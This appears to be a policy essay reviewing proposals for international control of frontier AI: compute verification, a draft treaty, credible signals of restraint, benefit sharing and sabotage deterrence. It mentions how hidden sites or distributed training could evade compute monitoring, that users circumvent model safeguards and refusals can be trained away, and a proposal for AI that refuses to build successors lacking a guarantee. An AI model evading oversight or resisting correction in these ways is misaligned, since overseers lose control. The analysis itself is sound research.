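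In their model, inspectors must see enough to deter cheating, but not so much that their own government would rather attack or build up its arms than keep the deal. Suppose inspectors of AI sites could reach a 50 per cent chance of catching a cheat before they learned enough to make an attack tempting. In the examples above, that chance would be more than enough to deter cheating if racing alone were worth 12, but too low if it were worth 100. When no level of access meets both requirements, the two states make no deal, even though both would prefer one. The trade-off is another commitment problem, because the inspecting state cannot credibly promise not to use what it learns.

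Coe and Vaynman find that without the trade-off, two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a state that cheated would gain nothing it could not have gained by arming openly with no agreement.

Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to make sure Germany stayed weak, and Britain resisted them because they would have exposed British weaknesses. Fear that inspectors would pass on what they learned also mattered in Iraq after 1991. The most successful interwar agreement covered only large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. Most of the Cold War agreements also dealt with weapons that each side could monitor by itself.

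Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off between transparency and security to be milder when a country has a free press, private companies run the inspected sites, and those sites hold few other secrets. American data centres fit that description better than Chinese ones, so identical inspections would probably pose a greater security risk to China than to the United States.

How hard it is to check an agreement depends on the technology as well as the country. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) examines how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses of 24 military technologies, and how widely armed forces and the economy use each one. When the uses look alike, inspectors have to look more closely, and if the technology is also widespread, a close look reveals more about other things, including trade secrets. For example, an inspector checking that a factory makes no armed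 drones might learn the design of a commercial drone's power system.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian uses look different** | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: agreements with several kinds of monitoring | Warships and aircraft: agreements relying on spies and satellites or on limited access |
| **They look alike** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and anti-satellite weapons: almost no agreements |

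Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the "dead zone" at the bottom right. They did not test AI directly, because their data exclude technologies that only improve other weapons or help to make them, such as microprocessors.

A technology's position in the table can change over time. In 1964 Washington and Moscow failed to agree on a freeze on ballistic missiles, largely because military rockets looked too much like space rockets. By the 1970s their launch sites looked completely different, with military rockets in silos on isolated ranges and civilian ones above ground at launch centres.

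### Whether the largest training runs stand out

Katzke and Futerman accept that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. They think a superintelligence project is different because it would need the largest data centres and no economy can depend on a system that does not exist yet. Inspectors would then be looking for something distinctive and rare, which is the easiest case in the table.

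Training the most advanced AI models has a large physical footprint. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) estimates that by 2030 a single training run could use tens of millions of chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 and draw about 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. Many steps in making AI chips also have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, compared with between 6 and 59 for each of the nuclear-related goods that exporting countries control.

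Regulators usually measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, a limit slightly below what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 needed. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100 chips would take about two years to perform that many operations.

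The weakest point in the argument is that size is only an indirect measure of danger. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. At that rate, a developer would need only 1/27 as much after three years. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven on its own, and nobody could have allowed for that in advance.

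Better algorithms also make secret sites more useful. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a site with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect one with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. By their figures, 1,000 hidden H100s would pass the 10²⁴-operation limit in about 12 days. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which American rules in 2024 called for extra scrutiny, would take them more than three years. After three years of progress in algorithms, the same chips could match the results of that run in about six weeks. A secret site of that size would therefore grow from a modest threat into a serious one unless the agreement also stopped research.

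Developers may not need one big site for a large training run. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could carry one out through distributed training, in which distant data centres work on the same model. Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that distributed training or much better algorithms would make control harder.

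They also overestimate how easily training can be separated from military and commercial work. They suggest keeping training clusters away from the computers that run AI for the armed forces, but companies train their strongest models to sell them, and the American military already uses Claude on Amazon's commercial cloud. An inspector who studies how a company trains its next model will also learn the unpublished methods it least wants competitors to know, and a foreign inspector could take that knowledge home without stealing any files.

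### Ways of checking

An agreement could combine several kinds of monitoring, each of which gives away something different:

| Method | What it detects | What it gives away | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip tracking** | Missing or diverted chips | How many chips a state has, and roughly where | Records and video checks are usable; location checks that a state cannot fake are not |
| **Data-centre inspection** | Chips missing from a known site, or extra ones | The site's layout, power supply and defences | Usable now |
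| **Monitoring of computing use** | Banned training on declared chips | Anything from very little to code, data and users' requests | Mostly still research |
| **Intelligence** | Large undeclared sites | Nothing that the watched state has agreed to show | In use now |
| **Whistleblowers** | Secret projects of any size | Whatever else the informants know | Familiar from other fields; AI informants would need protection abroad |

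These ratings cover only technical feasibility. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of such mechanisms, expressly leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty objections, which may well be what stops a government from agreeing.

**Chip tracking** starts at the factory, where inspectors could record each new chip and then follow it through sale and shipping to the data centre that installs it. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes ways to check later that a chip is still in the data centre. An auditor can direct a live video tour of the building, which is a fairly established technique. A newer idea is to ask the owner, at short notice, to send a chip back, which is hard to do if the owner has sold it to a smuggler.

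A chip could also report its own location. It would answer messages from servers in known places, and because no signal travels faster than light, a quick answer would prove that the chip is near the server. The chip would sign each answer with a secret key. Scher and Thiergart point out that anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else, so the method depends on hardware that a determined government cannot break into. Its advantage is that it would reveal little more than the chip's general location.

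Chips already in circulation are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and China is developing its own supply chain. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* presents American export controls as a chance to test tools for later agreements. That makes technical sense, but Chinese officials may be slow to trust equipment that the United States first used to keep chips from them.

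**Data-centre inspection** is the most familiar method. Inspectors visit a site, count the chips, and leave cameras and seals so that nobody can move the chips unseen. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and over 23,000 seals to check that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections as "currently deployable", but notes that they take a lot of labour and do not provide continuous monitoring. It also cites a judgement that the most demanding kind of audit, designed to catch active deception, is not yet feasible.

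An inspector can see that a hall holds 10,000 chips, but not what they are computing. The inspector's findings would also help an air force plan an attack. Iran hit data centres in the Gulf without inspecting them, so large sites can be located without inspections, but a floor plan showing the cooling plant and backup power would make another strike more effective.

**Monitoring of computing use** is meant to establish what the chips are doing. In one version, the operator logs every job, and inspectors choose some to rerun and check whether the results match. If the confirmed jobs account for nearly all the time the chips were running, too little time was left for a secret project.

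Inspectors would have to account for almost all of a large site's computing to rule out a banned run. By Scher and colleagues' figures, a run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 280,000 hours on one H100. A site with 10,000 H100s provides 7.2 million hours in a month. If inspectors can account for 95 per cent of that, the remaining 360,000 hours are more than enough for a banned run. Running the jobs again also means handing over code and data, so it would have to happen in a data centre that both governments trust not to leak them, which Scher and Thiergart say would be difficult to achieve.

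They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together must exchange enormous amounts of data, whereas chips answering users' questions send out only text. Inspectors could therefore let chips communicate freely within groups of, say, 128, but give each group only a low-bandwidth connection to the outside. The groups could still serve customers but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the code, and existing equipment would need only small changes. The method would stop working if someone found a way to train models with much less communication between chips.

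*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes recording all data entering or leaving an AI cluster, using equipment that does not require both sides to trust the same processor. Inspectors would still have to interpret the recording, and they would learn nothing from it about chips that a state had not declared.

The most intrusive version of these checks, considered in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), would run automatic filters over every request to an AI system and every answer, to catch people using it for forbidden research. The paper argues that a cheat with only a small secret site would be eager to use the large monitored ones. But whoever controlled the filters could learn what a country's companies, officials and citizens were asking their AI systems, and neither Washington nor Beijing seems likely to let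 the other do that.

Devices built into or attached to the chips might eventually let an inspector check compliance without learning anything else. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought developers could design and test one such device in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. A year later Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on chip-based controls and expected good ones to take another two to five years.

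**Intelligence** avoids the transparency–security trade-off because a state can use its own satellites and spies without needing its rival to grant access. It works well for detecting large sites. An H100 uses 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts before cooling and need power lines that are visible even in commercial satellite images. A thousand draw 0.7 megawatts, which could pass for ordinary industrial use.

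**Whistleblowers** can expose the small sites that satellites miss. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to building frontier models. A secret project would need some of these people, and any of them might reveal it. Scher and colleagues would offer informants and their families asylum, but they hesitate over cash rewards, which a government might see as paying its citizens to defect. Even without cash rewards, a foreign official who interviews a country's best AI researchers could look very much like a spy trying to recruit them.

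None of these methods has to be reliable by itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) combines six layers of checks, based on the chips, the equipment around them and people. If a secret project had to get past three independent checks, each with a 40 per cent chance of catching it, the overall chance of detection would be 78 per cent. That is well above the 18 per cent needed when racing alone was worth 12, but below the 91 per cent needed when it was worth 100. The checks would probably not be fully independent, though, because a government planning to cheat would design its project to get past all of them.

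### A draft agreement

Scher and colleagues have drafted a full treaty, with commentary on each article. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction, and their draft is mainly meant to prevent that. They acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, but the draft is still useful as a detailed example of what a strict agreement would involve.

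Under the draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition open to every country. Training runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. Anyone planning a run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ would have to submit the code and data and get written approval from both American and Chinese on-site inspectors. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into declared and monitored sites. Owners could keep their chips and keep running existing models. Because of the problem with algorithms, the draft would also ban research that would make general AI more capable or cheaper to train.

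Gathering the chips into a few places makes them easier to count and easier to destroy. Scher and colleagues regard this vulnerability as an advantage, since a state that knows its chips could be destroyed has less reason to break the agreement. Burdette and Demelash instead recommended dispersing and hardening data centres. A government cannot follow both recommendations, and one that doubts the agreement will last would be wise to follow Burdette and Demelash.

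The draft makes the same trade-off at military and intelligence sites, where it allows more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors. Neither government would sign without some such exception, but a rival would most expect to find a secret project at those sites.

A suspected violation would go through these stages:

1. The worried government notifies the suspect, which must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
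2. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the worried government can ask the coalition's Executive Council for a challenge inspection. Once the Council approves, the suspect has 24 hours to open the site, and officials can meanwhile search anyone leaving it.
3. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions".
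4. Protective actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. They are meant as a last resort, and the attacker must publicly state its target and the conditions under which it will stop.

The timetable is fast for diplomacy, and it would need to be, because 1,000 hidden chips could finish a banned run in 12 days.

The procedure might work against a smaller country, but not against the United States or China, the two that matter most. They would be the Council's only members at first, and it decides by consensus. If the United States suspected a secret Chinese site, China could block the inspection and any later finding that it had broken the agreement.

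Only the threat of force remains. The draft lets any member take protective action on credible evidence without the Council's approval. The Council reviews the action afterwards, but the United States and China can each veto a verdict on their own attacks. The other members promise not to treat a properly limited attack as aggression and not to retaliate. A nuclear power seems unlikely to keep that promise while missiles are hitting its data centres.

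This very ambitious agreement is meant to make a preventive attack less likely, by giving governments better information and a series of milder steps to take first, and to limit any attack that still occurred. It would not remove the danger, which fits the weak doubt about cooperation. Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic. They think few leaders would want to cheat once they understood how dangerous a race was, and that the prospect of conflict would deter the rest even if it were not written into a treaty.

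A government could also leave the agreement openly, but it would have to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its advanced chip-making equipment. A state leaving in order to race would have good reason to refuse, and the others would again have to rely on sanctions and force. Scher and colleagues mention a stronger safeguard, in which American and Chinese officials install switches that let each country permanently shut down the other's chips. The switches would make it much harder to leave and race, but either government could also use them to cripple a rival that had kept the agreement.

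## Promising not to misuse a lead

Inspectors can count a rival's chips and may one day be able to confirm what those chips are computing, but they cannot find out what the rival's government will do with a powerful AI system once it has one. Inspection also helps little if the leading state refuses to limit its AI work, because its rivals then have to decide whether they can accept the result.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could make its AI lead less frightening without giving it up. By restraint they mean a policy of not threatening other states' survival, even if AI would make this easy. They use "trampling" to mean using a decisive strategic advantage to put another country's existence at risk. They think restraint would serve American interests, since a war with a near-equal would be very damaging even if the United States won. At times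 during the Cold War, Washington designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war.

The definition is so narrow that a restrained superpower could still dictate the terms of trade or get its way in every territorial dispute. In the worked example of preventive war, the declining state attacked because it expected to lose most of its share of the stakes, and a promise to let it survive would not have changed that.

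### Why a sincere promise may not hold

Patell and Guest describe two obstacles to making a promise of restraint believable. The *power shift problem* is that a state may see its losses today as small compared with its future gains. A government that behaves well while other states can punish it may behave differently once they no longer can. Money is also a poor guarantee, because a sum that hurts now could be trivial to a country after AI has made its economy many times larger.

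The *type shift problem* is that leaders and their aims change. Theories of signalling usually assume that each state has a fixed "type", in this case its appetite for domination, which rivals try to infer from its behaviour. But a president who makes a sincere promise may leave office before the AI system is finished, and one who stays may find domination more attractive as it comes within reach. Nobody has ever held that much power, so rivals have no record of how leaders behave with it and may assume the worst.

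### Four ways to back a promise

A promise is more believable if it costs something. Quek, in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, sorted such costs by when a state pays them and whether the amount depends on what it does later. He was mostly interested in how states show that they are willing to fight. Patell and Guest adapt his categories to showing that a state will hold back:

| Signal | When the state pays | An AI example | How the power shift weakens it |
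|---|---|---|---|
| **Tying hands** | Later, if it breaks the promise | A president publicly vows to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty | A dominant state may not mind losing its reputation |
| **Sunk costs** | Now, whatever it does later | The government builds a laboratory to make AI models obey published limits | A state planning to dominate would gladly pay too |
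| **Instalment costs** | Later, whatever it does | The government pays that laboratory's running costs every year | The same |
| **Reducible costs** | Now, with a refund if it keeps the promise | The government puts valuable AI chips in another country, which can seize them | The deposit may be too small |

Public promises are also weak because they rely on somebody punishing the leader who breaks them, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States gained by it. Other countries normally punish a state that cheats by refusing to deal with it again, which would matter less to a state that no longer needed them. Patell and Guest think such a state would still lose something by breaking its promise, because ruling as a hated tyrant is worse than prospering among willing partners, but probably not enough to make the promise credible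 by itself.

The type shift most weakens sunk and instalment costs as signals. At best these show what the present government is like, and they give its successor no reason to keep the promise. Tying hands and reducible costs can restrain a successor as well, if it would lose enough by breaking the promise.

### How large the penalty must be

A small game in the paper's appendices shows how large the penalty for breaking such a promise needs to be. In the game, the United States is on course for a decisive advantage, and its rival does not know whether it is facing a restrained or an aggressive United States. The United States first chooses the penalty it will suffer if it breaks its promise. The rival then attacks or waits. If the rival waits, the United States decides whether to use its advantage against it.

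Suppose each side loses 10 in a preventive war, and the rival loses 100 if America tramples it. An aggressive America gains 50 from trampling, a restrained one gains nothing, and both countries score 0 if peace lasts. If the penalty for breaking a promise not to trample is 30, an aggressive America still gains 20 by breaking it. A rival that understands this and is sure America is aggressive will attack now and lose 10 rather than wait and lose 100. An aggressive America no longer gains from trampling once the penalty reaches 50.

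The penalty therefore has to match the whole gain from domination, however destructive a war would be. If AI made domination worth 500, the penalty would have to be 500. If there were only an even chance that anyone could impose it, it would have to be 1,000. Bad press and lost votes are unlikely to amount to a penalty that large.

When the penalty is large enough, aggressive and restrained governments both make the promise and keep it, so the promise works but reveals nothing about a government's character. In the game, an aggressive government has a reason to refuse the promise only in the unusual case where the penalty is at least 60 and the government fears being overtaken so much that it prefers an immediate war to leaving its advantage unused.

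The same numbers show why sunk costs fail. A restrained America would give up at most 10 to avoid the war, since that is all it would lose by fighting. An aggressive America would give up as much as 60, because it would avoid that loss and also gain 50 from exploiting its rival afterwards. Any sacrifice large enough to deter the aggressive government would therefore also deter the restrained one.

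A refundable deposit must also be worth at least 50, which is a lot to risk on a rival's good judgement. In the game, Washington loses the deposit if the rival attacks anyway, so a government that puts up 50 loses 60 if its reassurance fails.

Finally, Patell and Guest add the type shift, a chance *p* that a restrained government turns aggressive before the advantage arrives. The rival then loses 100*p* on average by waiting, so it waits only if *p* is 10 per cent or less. This calculation assumes that the newly aggressive government would break the promise despite the penalty. It would keep the promise if the penalty and the gain were both 50, but break it if it valued domination at, say, 80. The penalty therefore has to be large enough to deter the most aggressive successor the rival can plausibly imagine.

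### Removing the option to dominate

If no penalty is large enough to deter trampling, a state could try to make it impossible. Patell and Guest call such measures foreclosure guarantees. American developers might build AI systems that lack the abilities most useful for domination, such as designing revolutionary weapons. Or they might build systems that have those abilities but refuse to use them for domination, no matter who asks.

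Neither kind is feasible yet. Users regularly get AI models to do things their developers tried to prevent, and anyone who holds a model's weights, including a government, can cheaply train its refusals away. Withholding dangerous abilities is also hard, because they tend to come with general ability. Even a model that did only ordinary science might invent something its owner could turn into a weapon.

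A rival would also need proof that every known American system has the guarantee and that no secret system exists. Brundage's *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* points out that providing this proof involves the same trade-off with security and trade secrets as inspection does.

AI systems help to build the next generation of AI systems, so a guarantee that covers only today's models could soon be worthless. Patell and Guest suggest that each system might refuse to help build a successor that lacks the same guarantee. They acknowledge the danger in this, because developers want to be able to correct an AI system whose goals turn out to be wrong, and a guarantee that nobody could remove would deliberately take away some of that ability. Someone could also use the same technique to make much worse principles permanent.

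### What Washington could do now

Patell and Guest do not expect any single measure to be convincing, but they think several together might be. Diplomacy is the easiest place to start. Private assurances prove little because they are so easy to give, but regular talks would let a rival notice if American aims began to change. They would also let Washington find out whether anyone believed its assurances.

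AI developers could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, or constitutions, which set out how their models should behave. The United States has already promised to respect that principle in the United Nations Charter, among other places. The government could then require a public process for changing the principle, audits whenever someone removed it, and strict limits on who may use a version without it. These rules would make the principle harder, and possibly embarrassing, to abandon. However, they would also confirm to suspicious observers in Beijing that versions without it might exist.

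Hardware could eventually make such limits harder to remove. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a tamper-resistant processor, attached to each AI chip, that could verify what the chip had done or block forbidden uses. Rivals might design it together, or each bloc might supply its own processor and have the device lock if the two disagreed. The technology could take several years to develop. Even then, inspectors would have to monitor a country's entire research system to prove that it was not working on some unforeseen way to disable its rivals' nuclear weapons.

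Restrictions on the use of force don't require new technology. The American constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents have often ordered limited attacks without asking for its approval. Under the War Powers Resolution, they must report to Congress within 48 hours and normally end the fighting within 60 days, although in 2011 the government maintained that its air strikes in Libya did not count as "hostilities". Patell and Guest want Congress to have a say before any first strike, which they define as an attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation.

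The wording would matter a great deal. A bill from 2014 defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week, or that the president expects to last that long. An AI-enabled first strike might be over in an afternoon and involve no soldiers. Presidents can also limit what they tell Congress about covert operations, sometimes informing only eight of its leaders, and the defence secretary can keep certain secret weapons programmes from all but a handful of members. Patell and Guest would tighten both rules. Tighter rules would reassure a rival only if it believed that American legislators, once informed, would object to using the weapon.

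### Deposits, shields and automatic penalties

The remaining proposals are much more radical, and Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept them today.

**Escrow** means handing something valuable to a third party, which returns it only if the owner keeps its promise. If the assets came back on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait until then. AI chips would avoid this problem because they could stay abroad indefinitely while Americans used them remotely. The host could destroy them as soon as it noticed an attack, so the United States would have to overpower the host and the rival at the same time. But nobody knows how many chips would be enough, and hosting them abroad would create new targets for sabotage.

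**Active shields**, which the engineer Eric Drexler proposed in the 1980s, are weapons that cannot fire first. They would have to make up a large part of the arsenal, and both sides would have to be unable to fool them about whether an attack had begun. A simpler version would disable itself on crossing a certain border, so it would only need to detect its location. But a nuclear missile that could not enter Russian airspace could not retaliate against Russia, so the simpler version looks better suited to drones than to the weapons that deterrence depends on.

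**Automatic degradation** would punish a first strike without anyone having to decide to do so. For example, a switch might cut power to important American military data centres if it detected an American attack. A 2015 UN resolution on Iran's nuclear programme worked somewhat like this, because sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them off. But an enemy who could fake evidence of an attack could use such a switch to disable American defences.

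### When a rival is unsure

Patell and Guest conclude that it is very difficult to reassure a rival that is certain the United States will gain a decisive advantage and will want to use it. Doing so might take both a large political effort and technical breakthroughs. They are more hopeful about a rival that doubts either the advantage or the desire to use it, because the signals then don't have to change its beliefs as much.

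In the earlier example of three uncertain beliefs, the government put the danger at 12.5 per cent, just above the 10 per cent at which it would attack. If American signals lowered only its estimate of the chance that America would want to use a decisive advantage, from 50 per cent to below 40, the government would wait. If it were already certain that America could and would get such an advantage, the signals would have to lower that estimate much further, to below 10 per cent.

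The promise may not have to last forever. A rival that expects to catch up in two years only needs to believe that it will be safe until then.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, briefly reject reassurance, arguing that states cannot trust rivals with superintelligence and that American assurances of peaceful use would not comfort Russia. This is surely right about assurances with no penalty attached, which Patell and Guest also consider weak. But a penalty does not depend on trust in the same way, because a Russian government that believed nothing Washington said could still count the chips Washington would lose if it broke its promise.

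Hendrycks and Khoja's choice of Russia as an example also makes reassurance look harder than it might be with other states. Russia's AI programme is weak, so it has little reason to expect an American lead to be temporary. They suggest Russia might prefer preventive war if it could neither disrupt its rivals' work nor steal their models. China is much closer behind the United States, so a promise that lasted only until it caught up would reassure China far more than Russia.

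The more serious difficulty they raise is time. They expect that once AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves, superintelligence could follow within months or years. A rival that saw this happening would lose most of its doubts, and the signals would then have to be much more reassuring than before. New laws and secure hardware might take longer to put in place than the rival was willing to wait. Washington would therefore have to adopt them while its rivals were still unsure, when the danger of war seemed low and the sacrifice was hard to justify to voters. The claim that states cannot trust each other with superintelligence is too strong for that earlier period, though it may well hold later.

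### How a frightened government would read the signals

All of this assumes the rival reads the signals roughly as Washington intends. In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2020) challenge the idea that a signal is convincing simply because it is costly. People fit new evidence to their existing beliefs, as Jervis argued, so how convincing a signal is depends partly on who receives it, and the officials who most need reassurance may be the hardest to reassure.

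*Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on a representative sample of Americans, found that respondents took another state's mobilising a small part of its army as credible evidence of hostility, but did not see the withdrawal of even a large part as conciliatory. The result may not hold for officials in Beijing, although elites and ordinary citizens respond alike in most such experiments. If it does hold for them, one new AI weapon could undo the effect of several gestures of restraint.

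The margin for error is small. If a wary government in the example above lowered its estimate of American hostility only from 50 to 45 per cent, it would still put the danger at just over 11 per cent and attack.

Some of the signals could also mislead. Patell and Guest admit that new rules for AI-derived weapons might suggest that such weapons were coming soon. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, warns that officials may misinterpret signals if they lack the background to judge what another country's technology can do. It also finds that promises are more credible when government and industry leaders say compatible things. For example, a president's promise of restraint would have been less convincing in the week that Anthropic's chief executive called a Chinese lead a grave danger.

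Still, some of the proposals are easier to misread than others. A foreign official has to interpret American politics to judge a speech or a new congressional procedure. Chips located in a third country require much less interpretation, and even a government that expects bad faith can take them into account in its plans. A frightened government would find this kind of signal the easiest to believe, but it is also the kind Washington would be most reluctant to accept.

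### Sharing benefits or control

A weaker state may want more than a believable promise of survival. Aarne and Petrie distinguish *sovereignty guarantees*, which assure a state that AI will not threaten its security, from *balance of power guarantees*, which stop anyone from getting too far ahead. A leading state would much rather give a sovereignty guarantee, because it would then keep most of the gains from its lead. A weaker state that accepted one would later be far behind economically and technically, while facing technologies that nobody had foreseen when it signed. It therefore has good reason to demand a balance of power guarantee while it still has the leverage to get one.

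Sharing the gains from AI might narrow this difference. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis say leading countries could share the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, or the money they earn from it. One possible motive is to make losing the race seem less bad, so that countries race less recklessly. But sharing resources can spread dangerous abilities, and sharing access can leave the receiving country dependent on the system's owner.

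In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Michel Justen distinguishes sharing benefits from sharing power, which he takes to mean anything that significantly strengthens the recipient relative to the giver. He doubts that benefits alone would persuade China to stop developing its most advanced AI, because the United States could later break the deal and keep complete control of the technology.

In the worked example of preventive war, the declining state valued peace at 5 and fighting at 5.7. A transfer worth a little over 0.7 would have prevented the war, but only if the rival could never take it back, even by force. Alternatively, the rival could have shared enough power to keep the declining state's later chance of winning a war at 30 per cent instead of 20. That would have raised the value of peace to 6 without any promise, because the declining state could have defended its larger share.

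So a scheme that shares only benefits has to guarantee that they will last after the giver no longer needs to be generous. Access to a model over the internet doesn't guarantee this, since the owner can cut it off instantly. Money already paid is more secure, and so is knowledge. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence, so all have reason to share solutions to that problem. The giver can't take back a safety method once a rival has learned it, but the method doesn't protect the rival from an AI system that works as its owner wishes.

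Sharing carries other risks. Justen warns that a country might speed up its AI programme to be paid more for stopping, and that a gift of improved missile defence could upset nuclear deterrence.

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes letting foreign governments and citizens, including those of rival countries, buy shares in the company building powerful AI, perhaps up to 20 per cent for any one country. Every share would bring votes as well as profits, though some classes of share would carry many more votes than others. Powerful people in rival countries would then have their own money at stake in the company's success. Some of the company's data centres would be abroad, where the host governments could seize them if Washington broke its word. Bostrom concedes that this is not enough to make America's rivals abandon their own projects, especially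 as the United States might refuse to sell them the most capable systems, but he thinks it might make those projects smaller or less urgent.

Several governments could instead build powerful AI together. They would have to agree on what the system should do. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) warns that if they could not agree, each might prefer to race to build its own. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* cites Intelsat, an international satellite organisation, as proof that countries can jointly build a commercially and strategically important technology.

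Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns that precedent into a draft treaty. The United States and eight allies would be the founding members. Each founder's leaders could shut down the project's data centres. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and unlocking the weights would require two-thirds of the founders to agree. These measures are meant to stop the United States from seizing the system. Non-members that stopped training frontier models would receive a share of the profits and a promise that nobody would use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty.

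China could buy shares but could not be a founder, so it would have no shutdown switch and no part of the weights. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. The United States would hold 52 per cent and the other founders a combined 15 per cent, giving them 67 per cent together, enough to pass major decisions without any other votes. The design gives America's allies some real protection against the United States, but China would have to rely on the founders' promise.

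## Threatening sabotage instead of trusting agreements

A government that does not want to rely on a rival's promise can threaten to wreck the rival's AI programme if it goes too far. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) built a strategy around such threats and called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Their argument has four steps:

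1. A state will not sit still while a rival bids for dominance through AI. If the rival keeps control of a superintelligence, it may be able to dominate everyone else. If it loses control, everyone is in danger.
2. States are able to stop such a bid, because the most advanced AI depends on hardware that they can find and damage.
3. Each government knows that its rivals have both the motive and the means.
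4. Each therefore expects a bid for dominance to fail, and holds back.

Hendrycks and colleagues meant MAIM both as a forecast and as a recommendation, and someone could accept either without the other. Oscar Delaney of IAPS has estimated the probability of the forecast, assuming that the United States is ahead and China is the one making threats. He thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If it does, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China will carry out sabotage serious enough to delay American AI by six months. If that happens, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down. Together, these estimates imply about a 25 per cent chance that all three happen, and a 17 per cent chance that China carries out the sabotage but the United States does not back down. They are one analyst's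 guesses, but they show that someone can take MAIM seriously and still expect it to fail.

### What MAIM needs from the rival

The threatened responses escalate in steps, which gives the rival several chances to stop. A worried state would start with spying and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally hostilities against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

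To keep escalation under control, Hendrycks and Khoja say governments should explain the ladder to each other in advance, discuss their red lines, and let rivals verify some of what they are doing. Governments should also avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that the protection looks like a drastic escalation. The original proposal also calls for building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and for ways to tell dangerous projects from sites that only run consumer services.

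A government can spy, prepare cyberattacks and announce red lines on its own, but it needs a rival's agreement to inspect the rival's data centres or choose where they are built. Hendrycks and Khoja say that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaties, while more stable forms include verification and enforcement. So MAIM is not really an alternative to cooperation. Its defenders are close to the weak doubt, since they think agreements can work if a threat backs them.

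### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven features that made nuclear deterrence stable, such as unmistakable attacks, clear warning of them, and weapons that would survive to be used in retaliation. They think MAIM clearly lacks four of the seven and may lack the other three.

A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows how much surviving weapons matter. A nuclear first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is greater than

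(*I* + (1 − π)*D*) ÷ π,

where π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, *D* is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and *I* is a fixed cost of acting. Suppose *D* is 100 and *I* is 1. If the strike has a 90 per cent chance of success, a prize of just over 12 is enough. At 50 per cent the prize has to exceed 102, and at 10 per cent it has to exceed 910. A state with well-hidden missiles can therefore afford to wait. The paper's model of an AGI race has no such protection, because it assumes that a winner who keeps control dominates the loser completely. If the winner loses control, the loser is ruined too.

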